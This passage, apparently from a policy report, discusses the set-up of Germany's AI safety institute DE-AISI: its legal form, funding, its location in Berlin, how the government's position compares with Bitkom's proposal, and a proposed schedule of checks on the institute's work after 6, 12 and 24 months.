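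The SPRIND statute also lets the company carry over 30 per cent of its annual federal allocation into later years and move the money between approved purposes. If DE-AISI received the €75 million a year that Bitkom asks for, the same rule would let it carry over €22.5 million, which it could spend on computing time when developers release several important models at once.

Bitkom suggests that the cabinet could found the company quickly and parliament could pass the special rules in addition. But if the law took a year, the institute would have to recruit its founding team, the people Bitkom considers most important, under the ordinary pay limits.

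Making the institute a company would not by itself make it independent of ministers, because the government, as the only shareholder, would appoint the executive director and could give instructions. Pralle and colleagues see this as an advantage because it keeps the institute accountable to elected politicians. But a minister could use the same power to delay an embarrassing report. The government could reduce that risk by writing founding rules for the company that bar instructions about scientific findings. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public authority could be as flexible as a company.

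### The choice of Berlin

Several cities wanted the institute. The government of Saarland offered to help with the rent in Saarbrücken, which has a university, the DFKI, a large cybersecurity research centre and branch offices of both the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and individual members of parliament campaigned for Dresden and Darmstadt. In Bonn, the institute would have been next to the BSI's headquarters.

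The German government chose Berlin for its AI safety institute. dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an* (2026) reports that the digital ministry, the interior ministry and the chancellery all took part in the decision, probably because they wanted the institute close to the government. Pralle and colleagues find the location sensible for a body that will brief ministers at short notice and may handle classified documents. Germany moved the headquarters of its foreign intelligence service to Berlin for similar reasons. Pralle and colleagues also think the capital may make it easier to recruit specialists.

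The decision covers only the first phase, so the contest may start again. Saarland's economy minister has said the state will try for the second phase. A specialist from London or San Francisco would therefore have to accept a job without knowing which city it will be in after a few years.

### Where Germany stood in November 2026

The table compares Bitkom's proposal with what the government had done or announced.

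| Question | Bitkom's proposal, June 2026 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Research and briefings on serious risks; no regulation | No regulation; opportunities as well as risks |
| Organisation | State-owned company attached to the digital ministry | Joint unit of the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur under the digital and interior ministries |
| Head | Technical expert with an international reputation, hired first | Still undecided when the Bundestag debated AI in the autumn |
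| Money | At least €100 million for the first two years, then at least €75 million a year | No concrete long-term plan in late October |
| Testing | Current and coming frontier models | No BSI test of Mythos by late October |

The position on money comes from a government answer to parliament, which the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) summarises. The government had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation or staff either, and intended to build it up step by step. mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung* reports that the BSI was discussing Mythos with Anthropic but had not tested the model itself. (The article also mentions up to €250 million for secure AI. That sum is for a contract for AI platform services and does not pay for the institute.)

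Germany has built the easy parts of its institute first. It has an office, a name and a mandate without regulatory powers, but there is no sign yet of the independent technical team that would persuade a developer to share a model. In a letter quoted by dpa, Bavaria's digital minister says the federal government itself described access to very capable models as the institute's main purpose. The institute has yet to show that it can get that access.

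On 13 November the Bundestag debated a motion from the Greens, an opposition party, to develop DE-AISI into a capable and independent testing body. The motion also calls for more staff, money and equipment for the BSI. Members sent the motion to committee (Bundestag, *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, 2026).

Joint statements with Britain and France indicate that Germany wants DE-AISI to join the Network. The Network has not published entry requirements, so Germany cannot know which of these gaps it has to close first. A test that the existing institutes could repeat would probably help its case for joining more than settling DE-AISI's legal form.

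### Checks after 6, 12 and 24 months

A government can announce a mandate and a budget on the first day, but outsiders need evidence that the body does good work. The schedule here is a proposal that neither the Network nor any government has adopted. It relies on evidence that a university, a journalist or a parliamentary committee could check without seeing secret material.

| Time since opening | Check | Evidence |
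|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Reproduce a published evaluation | The body repeats another institute's test on an open-weight model, publishes its settings and explains any difference |
| 6 months | Publish the ground rules | A mandate, a rule for serious findings and the name of the technical head |
| 12 months | Report a fault that a developer confirms | The developer says what was wrong and what it changed, and the body tests the new version |
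| 12 months | Let others repeat a test | An outside team follows the body's published instructions and gets a similar result |
| 12 months | Pass a security review | An independent reviewer publishes a summary that includes any incidents |
| 24 months | Have a result used by a regulator | An official order, guideline or purchasing condition refers to the finding |
| 24 months | Account for unpublished work | A list of all completed tests, with reasons for any secrecy |

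For the first check, the observers need to know how close two results should be. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the model answers 80 per cent of them correctly. Even with identical settings, the model may answer some questions differently the second time. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between two runs is at most √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 2.5 percentage points. The two scores should be within about 5 points of each other in 19 cases out of 20. If the new body gets 70 per cent, it has probably used different prompts, settings or grading, and it should find out which.

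The body should not choose its own test, because it may pick an easy one. A university or a Network member could choose the test from the public benchmarks that come with Inspect, the British testing software.

A developer's confirmation of a fault is stronger evidence than the body's own press release, but the developer controls it and may ignore a real fault or readily confirm a trivial one. If the product is on sale, outsiders can partly get around this by trying the same requests before and after the repair. Whether regulators act on the body's findings is also outside its control. In a country without an AI law, a health ministry's refusal to buy a chatbot because of those findings could count instead.

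A body that fails one of these checks may have a good explanation. Failing to reproduce a public test or publish the ground rules is more worrying, because the body can do both without anyone else's cooperation. A finance ministry could combine these checks with Bitkom's idea of releasing money in stages by holding back part of the second year's budget until the body has passed them.

Germany's first checks would fall at the end of February 2027, six months after the opening at the end of August 2026, and the others would follow in August 2027 and August 2028. DE-AISI could reproduce a published evaluation by February without a permanent legal form or access to Mythos. It would need an open-weight model, enough computing power and a few people who know how to run the test.
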